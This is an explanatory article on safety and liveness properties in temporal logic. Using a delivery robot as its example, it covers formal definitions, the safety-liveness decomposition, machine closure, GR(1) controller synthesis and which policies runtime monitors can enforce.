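# Safety before liveness: when a robot may fail its goals but not break its safety rules

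## What are safety and liveness properties?

A parcel-delivery robot in an office building must never hit anyone, and it must keep delivering. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that states requirements in mathematical logic and proves whether systems meet them, the first requirement is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Informally, a safety property means that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. The two requirements can conflict. If people fill a corridor all day, the robot can either wait or push through. In a common design, the robot must always maintain the safety property, even if deliveries run late or stop. Judging that design requires more precise definitions of both kinds of property.

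Leslie Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced safety and liveness properties for programs with several processes running at once. Ten years earlier, Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that a program that runs once and stops can only stop with a correct result (partial correctness), and that it does stop (termination). Few multiprocess programs are meant to stop, so Lamport generalised both ideas. Partial correctness became safety, the claim that something will not happen, and termination became liveness, the claim that something must happen. In his example of safety, a producer never puts a message into a full buffer, and a consumer never takes one from an empty buffer. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, describes safety as what the program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually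 do. He borrowed the names from Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent systems, where they have different meanings.

### Traces and temporal logic

Both kinds of property concern whole runs, since you can't tell from a single snapshot of the robot whether it keeps delivering. A trace is the sequence of states s₀ s₁ s₂ … that one run of a system produces. Logicians usually treat traces as infinite, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) extends a run that stops by repeating its last state forever. A property is the set of traces that meet a requirement, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce is in that set.

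A robot's physical state consists of many continuous quantities, which is too detailed for most requirements. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, reduce it to atomic propositions, statements that are either true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the lab" or "the robot is within wifi range". As their example robot drives around, its trace lists the propositions that are true: {lab, charger, wifi}, then {lab, wifi}, then {kitchen, wifi}, and so on. The trace gains an entry whenever this set changes. Other authors record the true propositions at fixed intervals, or once for every map cell the robot crosses, so the "next" entry in a trace is not necessarily one second later. Propositions can also describe the surroundings, such as whether there is a cup on the table. For the delivery robot, two are enough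 to start with: *collision*, true whenever the robot is in contact with a person, and *delivered*, true at the moment it hands over a parcel.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, combines atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⇒ (if … then), and adds operators for time:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next position of the trace.
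- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that one.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later position.

Only the operators X and U are basic. F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ, because φ always holds exactly when it never fails. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first position.

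The robot's two requirements now read:

G ¬collision

GF delivered

GF delivered means that at every position of the trace, a delivery must happen then or later, so the robot has to keep making deliveries forever. Without the G, F delivered would let the robot stop delivering after its first parcel.

Neither formula is much use alone. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Katoen, 2019) remarks that doing nothing easily fulfils a safety property. For example, a robot that never leaves its dock satisfies G ¬collision, as long as nobody walks into it. A robot that knocks somebody over on every trip can still satisfy GF delivered. Specifications for systems that interact with their surroundings therefore typically contain formulas of both kinds, as *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) notes. GR(1), a fragment of LTL that engineers use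 to compute controllers, also contains both kinds.

### The formal definitions

"Bad thing" and "good thing" are too vague to prove anything about. Lamport gave safety a rigorous definition in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness a year later, along with a slightly different definition of safety. Let Inf be the set of all infinite sequences of states and Fin the set of all finite ones. Write σᵢ for the first i states of a trace σ, and αβ for the finite run α followed by the infinite sequence β. A property P is a safety property if and only if

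∀σ ∈ Inf: σ ∉ P ⇒ (∃i ≥ 0: ∀β ∈ Inf: σᵢβ ∉ P)

A requirement P is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning after which nothing can make the trace satisfy P. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call such a beginning a bad prefix. G ¬collision is a safety property because any trace that breaks it contains a position where collision is true, and the trace up to and including that position is a bad prefix.

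A property P is a liveness property if and only if

∀α ∈ Fin: ∃β ∈ Inf: αβ ∈ P

A liveness property is one that any finite run can still go on to satisfy. GF delivered, which means that deliveries happen infinitely often, is a liveness property because any finite run, even one with no deliveries, can be followed by an endless series of deliveries.

Whether a run is "past repair" depends on the sequences in Inf, which contains every sequence of states, including those the actual robot could never carry out. If a robot's motor burns out and nobody will replace it, Inf still contains a continuation of its run in which the robot keeps making deliveries. Whether the robot can physically follow that continuation doesn't affect whether the requirement is a safety or a liveness property.

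Alpern and Schneider also tried stricter definitions. One of them, "absolute liveness", requires that any trace satisfying the property still satisfy it after any finite run is added to the front. This excludes G (order ⇒ F delivered), which requires that a delivery follow every order. A trace with no orders and no deliveries satisfies this formula, but if a run ending with an order is added to the front, that order is never delivered. Because a promise to answer every request is a very clear case of liveness, they kept the looser definition. They did not claim to have proved it correct, and thought it naive to hope for such a proof because the informal notions are not well defined. They did argue that no looser definition would work, because if a property fails their test, some finite run cannot be extended to satisfy it, so the property forbids a bad thing and is partly a safety property.

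### Why only a safety violation has a first moment

If a trace violates a safety property, it has a bad prefix, and therefore a shortest one. Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix minimal when no shorter prefix of it is bad. The violation occurs at the last state of the shortest bad prefix, which for G ¬collision is the first contact. Every longer prefix of the trace is also bad, so no later state can undo the violation.

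Suppose instead that the robot delivers a parcel at noon on Tuesday and never delivers another. It violates GF delivered, but not at any particular moment. On Wednesday, or even a year later, the run so far could still be continued in a way that satisfies the requirement. Only the infinite trace as a whole violates the formula. Alpern and Schneider describe a related asymmetry. A bad thing has to happen at an identifiable point, whereas a good thing such as "progress again and again" can consist of infinitely many separate events.

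The difference shows up in any program that monitors the robot while it runs. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study LTL₃, a variant of LTL for such monitors. After each observation, the monitor outputs "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. For G ¬collision, the output is "?" until the first collision and "false" from then on. It never becomes "true", because a collision could always happen later. For GF delivered, the output is always "?". Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, makes the same point with the requirement that every request is eventually answered, which no finite observation can prove or refute.

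Liveness violations can still be found by analysing the robot's program, though not by watching the robot. In a model with finitely many states, a violation is a cycle, such as one in which the robot yields at a doorway, backs off, returns and yields again without ever making the delivery. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. Proving a liveness property requires a quantity that cannot keep falling forever, such as the number of map cells between the robot and the recipient's desk, and a proof that it keeps falling until the delivery happens.

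In a passage from 2000 that Katoen quotes, Lamport calls it meaningless to ask whether a real system satisfies a liveness property, since real systems do not run forever. Liveness approximates what people really want, which is an answer within a reasonable time, and it spares them the timing assumptions they would need to prove that stronger claim. For example, nobody who orders a parcel wants it merely "eventually", but adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property.

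### Every property splits into a safety part and a liveness part

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, with safety properties as the closed sets of traces and liveness properties as the dense ones, but the argument can also be stated in plain terms.

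For any property P, let its closure C be the set of traces whose every finite prefix is also a prefix of some trace in P. A trace outside C has a prefix that no trace in P shares. No trace in C can have that prefix either, so the prefix is bad for C, and C is a safety property. Now let L contain all traces in P and all traces outside C. The intersection of C and L is exactly P, because intersecting with C removes the traces that were added to P to form L.

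It remains to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite run α has a continuation in L. If some trace in P begins with α, that trace is in L. If no trace in P begins with α, every continuation of α falls outside C and so lies in L. Amjad and colleagues have since proved the theorem in a different way and checked their proof with Isabelle, a proof assistant.

For a concrete case, suppose the delivery robot must not enter the server room until a technician has unlocked it. With a for "the robot enters" and b for "the technician unlocks", the formula is ¬a U b. By the definition of U this demands two things. The robot stays out before the unlocking, and the unlocking does take place. To separate them one needs the weak until, W, which does not require its right-hand side ever to happen:

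φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ

The split is then

¬a U b = (¬a W b) ∧ F b

If ¬a U b holds, then ¬a W b and F b follow immediately. Conversely, suppose ¬a W b and F b both hold. Then either ¬a U b holds or a never happens. If a never happens, F b still means that b happens at some point, with no a before it, so ¬a U b holds in this case too.

¬a W b is a safety property, because in any trace that breaks it the robot enters a room that is still locked, and the run up to that entry is a bad prefix. This agrees with the general rule in *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic* that a formula built only from weak until and next, with negation only on atomic propositions, always expresses a safety property. F b is a liveness property, because after any finite run the room can still be unlocked.

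The split also shows which part of the requirement the robot can still satisfy when it can't satisfy all of it. If the technician has gone home for good, F b can no longer be satisfied, and the robot couldn't have prevented that, but it can still stay out of the room.

The liveness part can be written in more than one way. F b is stronger than it needs to be, since the L of the proof admits every trace that has already broken the safety part. Alpern and Schneider showed that, as long as there are at least two states, any property is the conjunction of two *liveness* properties. Take "either the robot never collides, or the corridor lights eventually stay on for good" and "either the robot never collides, or the corridor lights eventually stay off for good". Any finite run can go on to satisfy either sentence, but only a robot that never collides can satisfy both, so their conjunction is G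 ¬collision. A designer who sorted requirements by their wording could miss this safety rule. The closure is a more reliable guide because it depends only on which traces P allows. Katoen notes that it is the strongest safety property that can appear in any split of P into a safety part and a liveness part.

### Co-safety: goals that a robot can finish

"Reach the kitchen" differs from "keep delivering" in that the robot can be done with it. A co-safety property is one whose every satisfaction is complete at some finite point:

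∀σ ∈ P: ∃i ≥ 0: ∀β ∈ Inf: σᵢβ ∈ P

Kupferman and Vardi call the finite run σᵢ a good prefix, and some authors call co-safety properties guarantees. The complement of a safety property is always a co-safety property, and vice versa. Both classes suit monitoring because a monitor that has not yet reached a verdict can always still reach one, which *Runtime Verification* (2026) gives as a standard proposition.

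Some co-safety properties are also liveness properties, but neither class contains the other. F b belongs to both, because any finite run can be extended to reach b, and once b has happened nothing can undo it. GF delivered is a liveness property but not a co-safety property, because deliveries can stop forever after any finite run. ¬a U b is a co-safety property, because an unlocking (b) with no earlier entry (a) satisfies it permanently, but it is not a liveness property, because a premature entry violates it permanently. It is not a safety property either, because a trace in which neither a nor b ever happens violates it without having a bad prefix.

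Six requirements of the kind that people give to indoor robots, several of them from the example of Tumova and colleagues, sort as follows.

| Requirement | Formula | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep off the epoxy floor | G ¬epoxy | Safety | The first contact with the floor ends a bad prefix |
| After the kitchen, go straight to the meeting room | G (kitchen ⇒ X room) | Safety | A move from the kitchen to anywhere else ends a bad prefix |
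| Reach the kitchen | F kitchen | Liveness and co-safety | Always still possible, and final once done |
| Recharge again and again | GF recharge | Liveness | Always still possible, never final |
| Answer every order | G (order ⇒ F delivered) | Liveness | A late delivery can always still come, and so can another order |
| Visit the lab, and the office only after that | (¬office U lab) ∧ F office | Co-safety, not liveness | Final once done, but going to the office first spoils it |

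The kitchen rule shows that a safety property can restrict steps between states, not just single states. The robot may be in the lab, but it may not go there directly from the kitchen. A small change to a formula can also change which class it belongs to. Tumova and colleagues combine several such requirements into one formula and print the epoxy clause as ¬G epoxy, where they evidently mean G ¬epoxy. As printed, the clause means F ¬epoxy, a liveness property that a robot satisfies by being off the epoxy floor at least once.

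The table also shows that a property's class has little to do with danger. The rule against driving from the kitchen to the lab is a safety property in the same sense as G ¬collision, though nobody gets hurt if the robot breaks it. Alpern and Schneider list first-come-first-served among their examples, where the "bad thing" is serving someone out of turn. Conversely, a hospital robot that must eventually bring a patient insulin has a liveness requirement, and failing it could kill the patient. "Safety" describes the logical form of a requirement, in particular how violations occur over time, and "harm" is the better word for damage to people or things. Amjad and colleagues keep the terms "safety property" and "liveness property" but replace good and bad prefixes with "definitive" ones, which they describe as much the same notion "without any moral judgement".

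## When can a system not satisfy both?

The formulas G ¬collision and GF delivered are compatible, since a trace in which the robot delivers a parcel every ten minutes and never collides with anything satisfies both. Whether a real robot can produce such a trace depends on the building and the people in it. There may be no permitted route to the goal, the robot may have driven into a place it can't get out of, or people may keep standing in its way. These problems need different remedies, and some can be solved without giving up either requirement.

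### Requirements that contradict each other

Suppose that the robot must reach the office (F office) and keep off the epoxy floor (G ¬epoxy). It starts in the hall, and the only way out of the hall crosses the epoxy. The map then adds a requirement of its own:

hall ∧ G (hall ⇒ X (hall ∨ epoxy))

A robot that moves only as the map allows and never touches the epoxy stays in the hall throughout the trace, so it never reaches the office. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) calls a specification unsatisfiable when, as here, no trace satisfies it. What other people do makes no difference. To check for this problem, a designer can delete the forbidden regions from the map and see whether a route remains. If none does, somebody has to change the building, the rule or the goal.

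### Safe steps into a dead end

Suppose the robot now has a permitted route, but there is a storeroom next to the mail room where it collects parcels. The storeroom door swings inwards, locks behind the robot and has no handle on the inside. The storeroom is empty, so the robot can enter without hitting anyone. If it does, it will satisfy G ¬collision forever but never make another delivery.

Let S be the safety part of the specification, which requires the robot to start in the mail room, move only as the map allows and never collide. Let L be GF delivered. The run "mail room, storeroom" is consistent with S. Because L is a liveness property, Inf contains a continuation of this run with infinitely many deliveries, but every such continuation takes the robot through a locked door, which violates S. So the run can be continued to satisfy S or L, but not both.

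Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, gave a name to specifications that contain no such traps. They were studying how to prove that a detailed specification implements a more abstract one, and they described each specification by a state machine, which supplies the safety part, and a supplementary property, which usually supplies the liveness part. The pair (S, L) is machine closed if and only if

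S = closure(S ∩ L)

A specification with safety property S and liveness property L is machine closed if S equals the closure of S ∩ L, using the closure from the splitting theorem. This means that every finite run allowed by S can be extended to a trace that satisfies both S and L. The trace "mail room, storeroom, storeroom, …" is in S but not in the closure of S ∩ L, so the robot's specification is not machine closed.

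*Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, a message to the mailing list for Lamport's specification language TLA+, points out that any property can be written as a machine-closed pair. One way is to replace S with the closure of S ∩ L. For the delivery robot, this adds the rule "never enter the storeroom" to the safety part. The designer never wrote that rule, but it follows from the delivery goal and the map. A planner that checks only the written safety rules may drive into the storeroom, but one that computes the closure will stay out and can satisfy both requirements.

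The message also gives a small example of a pair that is not machine closed. A number x starts at 1 or 2 and can only double, and the goal is that x eventually equals 17. Since x is always a power of two, no run can reach the goal, so every run is in a dead end from its first state. The hall with the epoxy floor is another example of this extreme case.

In *Preserving Liveness* (1991), Abadi, Alpern and colleagues quote an earlier description of the danger, a scheduler "painting itself into a corner". *Machine Closure* (2020) illustrates it with paths on a grid, where any path that enters a shaded region gets stuck even though each of its steps obeys the safety property. Dederichs and Weber had proposed in 1990 that designers write only machine-closed specifications. Abadi and colleagues agreed that most reasonable specifications would have this form, but thought it neither desirable nor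 possible to insist on it. An abstract specification can be simpler without machine closure, and ordinary proof steps can destroy machine closure. For a robot, "obey the map, never collide, keep delivering" is easier to write than a list of every trap in the building, but somebody still has to find the traps. Stephan Merz notes in *Is there a decision procedure for telling whether a spec is machine-closed?* (2024) that an algorithm can decide the question for any finite-state system, but that he knows of no tool that does so.

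### An environment that can block the goal

Machine closure requires only that a good continuation exist. Suppose a colleague with a key sometimes opens the storeroom from outside. The run "mail room, storeroom" now has a continuation with endless deliveries, so the storeroom no longer prevents the specification from being machine closed. But the robot can't make the colleague come. To find out what the robot can achieve by itself, we have to separate its choices from other people's.

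Reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a specification, treats the problem as a game between two players. The system controls the outputs, such as where the robot drives, and the environment controls the inputs, such as whether somebody is standing in a doorway. In the version in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011), the environment chooses its inputs first in each turn, and the system chooses its outputs after receiving them. The system wins an infinite play if the resulting trace satisfies the winning condition. A player with no legal move loses.

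A strategy determines what the system does in each situation, possibly depending on what has happened before. A specification is realizable if some strategy satisfies it whatever the environment does, and the winning region is the set of states from which the system has such a strategy. The game models people in an office as opponents so that the guarantee covers everything they might do, even though they aren't trying to defeat the robot.

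*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) gives an example of a specification that is satisfiable but unrealizable. An arbiter decides which of two processes may use a shared resource. It must eventually grant every request, but it may grant nothing while an external signal *a* is false. If *a* is always true, the arbiter can do both. But the environment can send a request and then keep *a* false forever, so the arbiter must either grant the request while *a* is false or never grant it. The delivery robot is in the same position if it must pass through a doorway, may not enter while somebody is standing there, and cannot be sure that the person will ever leave. Impossibility results for distributed systems have a similar form, with delayed messages as the obstacle instead of a person.

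### Writing down what the environment will do

To make such a task realizable, designers add assumptions about the environment. GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, has a fixed place for them:

(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘᵉ) ⇒ (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₙˢ)

The assumptions are on the left, marked e for environment, and the guarantees are on the right, marked s for system. For the delivery robot, the terms could be as follows.

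| Term | Role | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| θᵉ | How the inputs start | The doorway is clear at first |
| ρᵉ | Which moves the environment may make | Nobody steps into the doorway while the robot is crossing |
| Jᵉ | What the environment makes true again and again | The doorway is clear |
| θˢ | How the outputs start | The robot is in the mail room |
| ρˢ | Which moves the system may make | The robot follows the map and never enters an occupied doorway |
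| Jˢ | What the system makes true again and again | The robot hands over a parcel |

In the GR(1) synthesis game, as *INPROVF* (2025) describes it, the safety constraints define the players' transition rules and the liveness goals define the winning conditions. The robot therefore cannot make a move that breaks ρˢ, however many deliveries that move would allow.

Goals that don't have the form GF J (J holds infinitely often) can often be rewritten that way. Bloem and colleagues specify a lift that must answer every call. In their model, a pressed call button stays on until the lift reaches that floor, so the specification only needs to require that, infinitely often, either the button is off or the lift is at the floor. "Every order is eventually delivered" can be rewritten the same way if the robot keeps a list of open orders.

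Synthesis takes much less computation with the restricted form. For full LTL, synthesis time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. A GR(1) game with m assumptions of the form GF Jᵉ, n goals and N states takes on the order of m·n·N² symbolic steps, each handling a whole set of states at once. But N grows quickly. In *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015) place a robot and a moving obstacle on a grid of 15 by 8 squares. Each position needs seven propositions, so the two positions alone give 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations.

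### A small game worked by hand

The following game has five states. The robot collects parcels in the mail room and takes them through a doorway to a desk. It always returns from the desk by a separate one-way corridor that nobody else uses. The storeroom is the trap from before, and nobody opens it from outside. A steep ramp also leads from the mail room to the doorway, but the robot can't brake on it. Each turn, people either leave the doorway clear or stand in it, and then the robot moves.

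| State | Possible next states if the doorway is clear | Possible next states if somebody is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail room | Mail room, desk, storeroom, ramp | Mail room, storeroom, ramp, collision |
| Desk | Mail room | Mail room |
| Storeroom | Storeroom | Storeroom |
| Ramp | Desk | Collision |
| Collision | Collision | Collision |

To find the states from which the robot can avoid a collision forever, start with every state except the collision and repeatedly remove any state from which people can force the robot out of the remaining set:

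X₀ = {mail room, desk, storeroom, ramp}

X₁ = {mail room, desk, storeroom}

X₂ = X₁

The first round removes the ramp because somebody may be standing at the bottom. The other three states stay because the robot can wait in the mail room or the storeroom and can always return from the desk. The second round removes nothing, so the calculation stops, and the robot can keep the safety property from any state in X₁.

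Next, we find the states from which the robot can also deliver forever. Without any assumption about the doorway, there are none. We start with Z₀ = X₁ and keep only the states from which the robot can force a visit to the desk and then move to a state in Z₀. The mail room fails because people can stand in the doorway forever, and the storeroom fails too. That leaves Z₁ = {desk}. From the desk, the robot can only go on to the mail room, which isn't in Z₁, so Z₂ is empty. A robot that starts at the desk can count that visit as a delivery, but it can't guarantee another.

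Now add the assumption GF clear, that the doorway is clear infinitely often. In the mail room the robot can wait while somebody is in the doorway and drive to the desk the next time it is clear. Either it reaches the desk or the doorway stays occupied forever, and in the latter case the assumption is false. The mail room therefore passes the test:

Z₀ = {mail room, desk, storeroom}

Z₁ = {mail room, desk}

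Z₂ = Z₁

The storeroom still fails because a robot locked inside it cannot use a clear doorway. The winning region is {mail room, desk}, so the task is realizable if the robot starts in either place.

The two regions differ only in the storeroom, where the robot can avoid collisions but can't deliver, so it needs a priority between its requirements. A synthesis tool that must satisfy both requirements from the storeroom returns no controller, even though staying put would keep everybody safe. In the mail room and at the desk, the robot can satisfy both requirements, so it needs no priority. On the ramp, even putting safety first can't guarantee safety, because the robot can't brake. If the designer can't justify the assumption GF clear, the winning region is empty and the robot needs a priority in all three states from which it can avoid collisions.

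A robot can stay in the winning region without ever delivering a parcel, for example by waiting in the mail room forever, even when the doorway is clear. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a shield, a runtime component that replaces an action only when it would break the specification. The shield blocks actions that lead out of the winning region, so the goals always remain achievable, but it does not force the robot to achieve them.

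### What a debugger tells the designer

A designer can see why the robot loses a game with five states, but in a game with thousands, "unrealizable" is not much help without an explanation. Synthesis tools offer two main kinds of explanation. One is a counterstrategy, a strategy with which the environment defeats every possible controller. For the arbiter, the environment requests the resource once and then keeps *a* false. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, describe simulations in which the designer plays the robot and the computer plays the environment, forcing the designer to break the specification. They class this as a high-effort method because the designer has to keep track of both sides' obligations and the computer's moves can be hard to interpret.

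The other explanation is an unrealizable core, a small set of requirements that no controller can satisfy together. *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language and its tools, describes a debugger that highlights the guarantees in such a core in the designer's editor. The core is locally minimal, so dropping any one of its guarantees removes that conflict. Kress-Gazit and Torfah write the arbiter's specification as three formulas, where r₁ and r₂ are requests and g₁ and g₂ are grants:

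φ₁ = G (r₁ ⇒ F g₁)

φ₂ = G (r₂ ⇒ F g₂)

φ₃ = G (¬a ⇒ ¬g₁ ∧ ¬g₂)

The minimal cores are {φ₁, φ₃} and {φ₂, φ₃}. Each pairs a liveness property with the safety property φ₃. A designer who saw only the first core might fix φ₁ and find the specification still unrealizable because of φ₂. This is a reason to compute all the cores, as the algorithm in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021) does.

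Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe two repairs. The designer can add the assumption GF a, which corresponds to GF clear for the robot. Or the designer can weaken the promises, replacing φ₁ with

G (r₁ ⇒ ((¬a ∨ g₂) W g₁))

and φ₂ with its mirror image. The first process may now wait as long as the resource is unavailable or the other process has it, even if that means waiting forever. The new formula is a safety property, which the arbiter violates at the first moment when the resource is available, the other process doesn't have it and the request still goes unanswered. The delivery robot's version would be a promise to deliver whenever the doorway allows it.

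Some tools propose repairs. The algorithm in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* analyses a counterstrategy and generates candidate assumptions to rule it out, but it can't check whether people in the building will behave as a new assumption requires. A designer who has a core must also still make the most important decision, which is what requirements to drop or weaken. Dropping φ₃ would resolve the arbiter's conflicts just as well as weakening φ₁ and φ₂, and the logic gives no reason to prefer either.

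### When an assumption is false

The GR(1) formula is an implication, so it is true whenever the environment breaks an assumption, even if the system doesn't satisfy its guarantees. Read literally, the formula even lets the system break its own safety rules to make an assumption false. Bloem and colleagues show this with two variables. The environment must keep x true and make x and y equal infinitely often. The system must keep y equal to x and make y false infinitely often. If both obey their safety rules, y is always true and the system fails its goal. But if the system always sets y to the opposite of x, it breaks its safety rule at every step and still satisfies the formula, because x and y are never equal and the environment's assumption fails.

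To close this loophole, Bloem and colleagues use a strict version of the implication, under which the system may break a safety guarantee only if the environment has already broken its initial condition or a safety assumption. A failed liveness assumption does not permit unsafe behaviour. If somebody stands in the doorway forever, which violates GF clear, the robot makes no more deliveries but still may not push through. The robot also could never establish that the assumption had failed, because the person might still leave.

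Strict implication still lets a robot make a *liveness* assumption false by safe means. In an example from Ehlers and colleagues, a robot on a 15-by-8 grid must patrol between two squares. They assume that a moving obstacle eventually steps aside if it has been next to the robot for long. In some positions, the controller produced by the standard method drives the robot away from its goal and pins the obstacle in a corner, where it can't step aside. The assumption fails, so the robot no longer has to patrol. Ehlers and colleagues fix this by requiring that, from every state the controller reaches, some continuation satisfies both the assumptions and the guarantees. This requirement resembles machine closure, extended to include the assumptions about the environment, and it doesn't change the computational complexity of synthesis.

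A broken safety assumption does more damage, because even strict implication then no longer requires the robot to follow its safety rules. In the controller that Bloem and colleagues construct, outputs are arbitrary after such a violation. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) gives a factory example. A robot must go from an assembly area to a loading area without sharing a region with an obstacle. The user assumes that the obstacle will stay in the walkway, so the synthesised plan goes through the aisle. Before the robot sets off, the obstacle moves into the aisle. If the robot still follows the plan, it may break the safety rule.

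A safety assumption breaks at a definite moment, so a monitor can detect the violation, and Meng and Kress-Gazit's software checks for one at every step. When the software relaxes the assumption to allow what the obstacle has just done, the task becomes unrealizable with the robot's existing skills, so the software searches for a new skill, here a route through the walkway. In *Leveraging Heterogeneous Capabilities in Multi-Agent Systems for Environmental Conflict Resolution*, by Cao, Ni and colleagues (2022), a quadcopter meets a door missing from its model, asks a two-legged robot to open it, and takes on a safe task while waiting. If no robot in the team can remove such an obstacle, synthesis fails again and a human operator has to step in.

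## Why should liveness give way and not safety?

When somebody stands in the only doorway and shows no sign of leaving, the delivery robot can wait, which delays its deliveries, or push through, which breaks G ¬collision. Most people would want it to wait, but a designer who builds a robot to put safety before liveness needs a more general reason. The usual reasons come from the logical form of the requirements: safety violations are permanent, monitors can detect and prevent them, and a robot can often avoid them by doing nothing. Permanence and detectability hold for every safety property, but neither has much to do with how harmful a violation is. The claims about prevention and doing nothing hold only for some safety properties.

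### A delay does not break a liveness property

A robot can wait for an hour, or even a year, and still satisfy GF delivered, because no finite delay violates a liveness property. Violating a safety property is permanent, so a robot that pushes forward and hits somebody can no longer satisfy G ¬collision. A robot that puts safety first may well satisfy both requirements.

But the robot must not keep waiting forever. If the corridor is always busy and the robot yields every time, it never delivers anything, even though no single wait violates GF delivered. The robot must also remain able to reach the goal, so it cannot wait in the locked storeroom.

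A more serious problem is that a violation of the formula is permanent even when the damage is not. If the robot touches the epoxy floor, its trace violates G ¬epoxy forever, even if a cleaner polishes out the mark in five minutes. Conversely, if the hospital robot brings the insulin a day late, its trace satisfies "eventually bring the insulin", but the patient may be dead. Also, after one collision, every continuation of the run violates G ¬collision, so the formula gives the robot no reason to avoid another.

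### Nobody can observe that a goal is lost

A robot waiting for a person to leave a doorway can never observe that the person will stay forever. A designer therefore can't prevent endless waiting by letting the robot push through only if the person is never going to leave. The robot could only follow a substitute rule, such as "push through after ten minutes", and would then sometimes push somebody who was about to step aside.

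The opposite exception, "drive on unless somebody is in the way", is much easier to apply because the robot can check the doorway before it moves. This difference supports the ranking better than detectability alone does.

A robot that knows its map can prove that some goals can no longer be achieved, such as deliveries after the storeroom door has locked behind it. Detecting safety violations is also of limited use. A monitor that outputs "false" at the moment of contact helps an investigator but does not protect the person the robot hits, because preventing the violation requires acting one step earlier.

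### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which requirements such a component can enforce. In his setting, computer security, a monitor follows a program step by step and terminates it if the next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and many operating-system mechanisms work this way. The monitor knows what the program has done so far but can't predict what it will do next, so the policy must meet three conditions:

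- The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If a finite run violates the policy, so does every continuation of it. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor can't let a bad run pass in the hope that it will turn good.
- Every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything other than providing the service, but it can't make the seller act. A monitor could likewise keep a loaded delivery robot from driving anywhere except to the right desk, but it couldn't make the robot set off. Schneider adds that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one, as a shield does, makes no material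 difference.

Halting monitors are also easy to combine. Several running together enforce all their policies at once, and a monitor for a strict policy also enforces any looser one. An engineer can therefore add a cautious monitor to a robot without understanding the robot's whole planner. A monitor that is too cautious blocks harmless behaviour, and in the extreme case all behaviour.

Such a monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program can't enforce this rule, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, halting does work, because a halted program takes no more steps.

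*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds a general theory on this point. It distinguishes controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, from actions it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One example policy forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If three ticks follow a request without a delivery, the run still complies, because the delivery may come before the next tick. The fourth tick breaks the policy, and the monitor can't prevent it. A policy is enforceable only if every violation becomes irreparable at an action that the monitor could have blocked.

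The delivery robot can observe other people's steps but not control them. If somebody walks into the parked robot, no monitor on the robot could have prevented the collision. A monitor can enforce the narrower rule "never drive into an occupied doorway" if the brakes work. On the steep ramp from the five-state game they don't, so the last action a monitor can block is driving onto the ramp. At that moment the doorway may still turn out to be clear, so a violation isn't yet inevitable. The designer therefore has to choose the stricter rule "never use the ramp", which also rules out trips that would have ended well.

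### Monitors that can do more than halt

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It models these monitors as edit automata and proves that they can enforce some liveness properties. The class it identifies is *renewal properties*, for which an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes comply. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually write an audit record.

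To enforce the audit rule, the monitor holds back the program's actions while letting the program continue as if they had taken effect. Once the program writes the audit record, the monitor releases them all. If the program never writes one, the monitor releases nothing, and the empty run complies with the rule. This method therefore guarantees that no action takes effect without an audit, but not that an audit ever happens.

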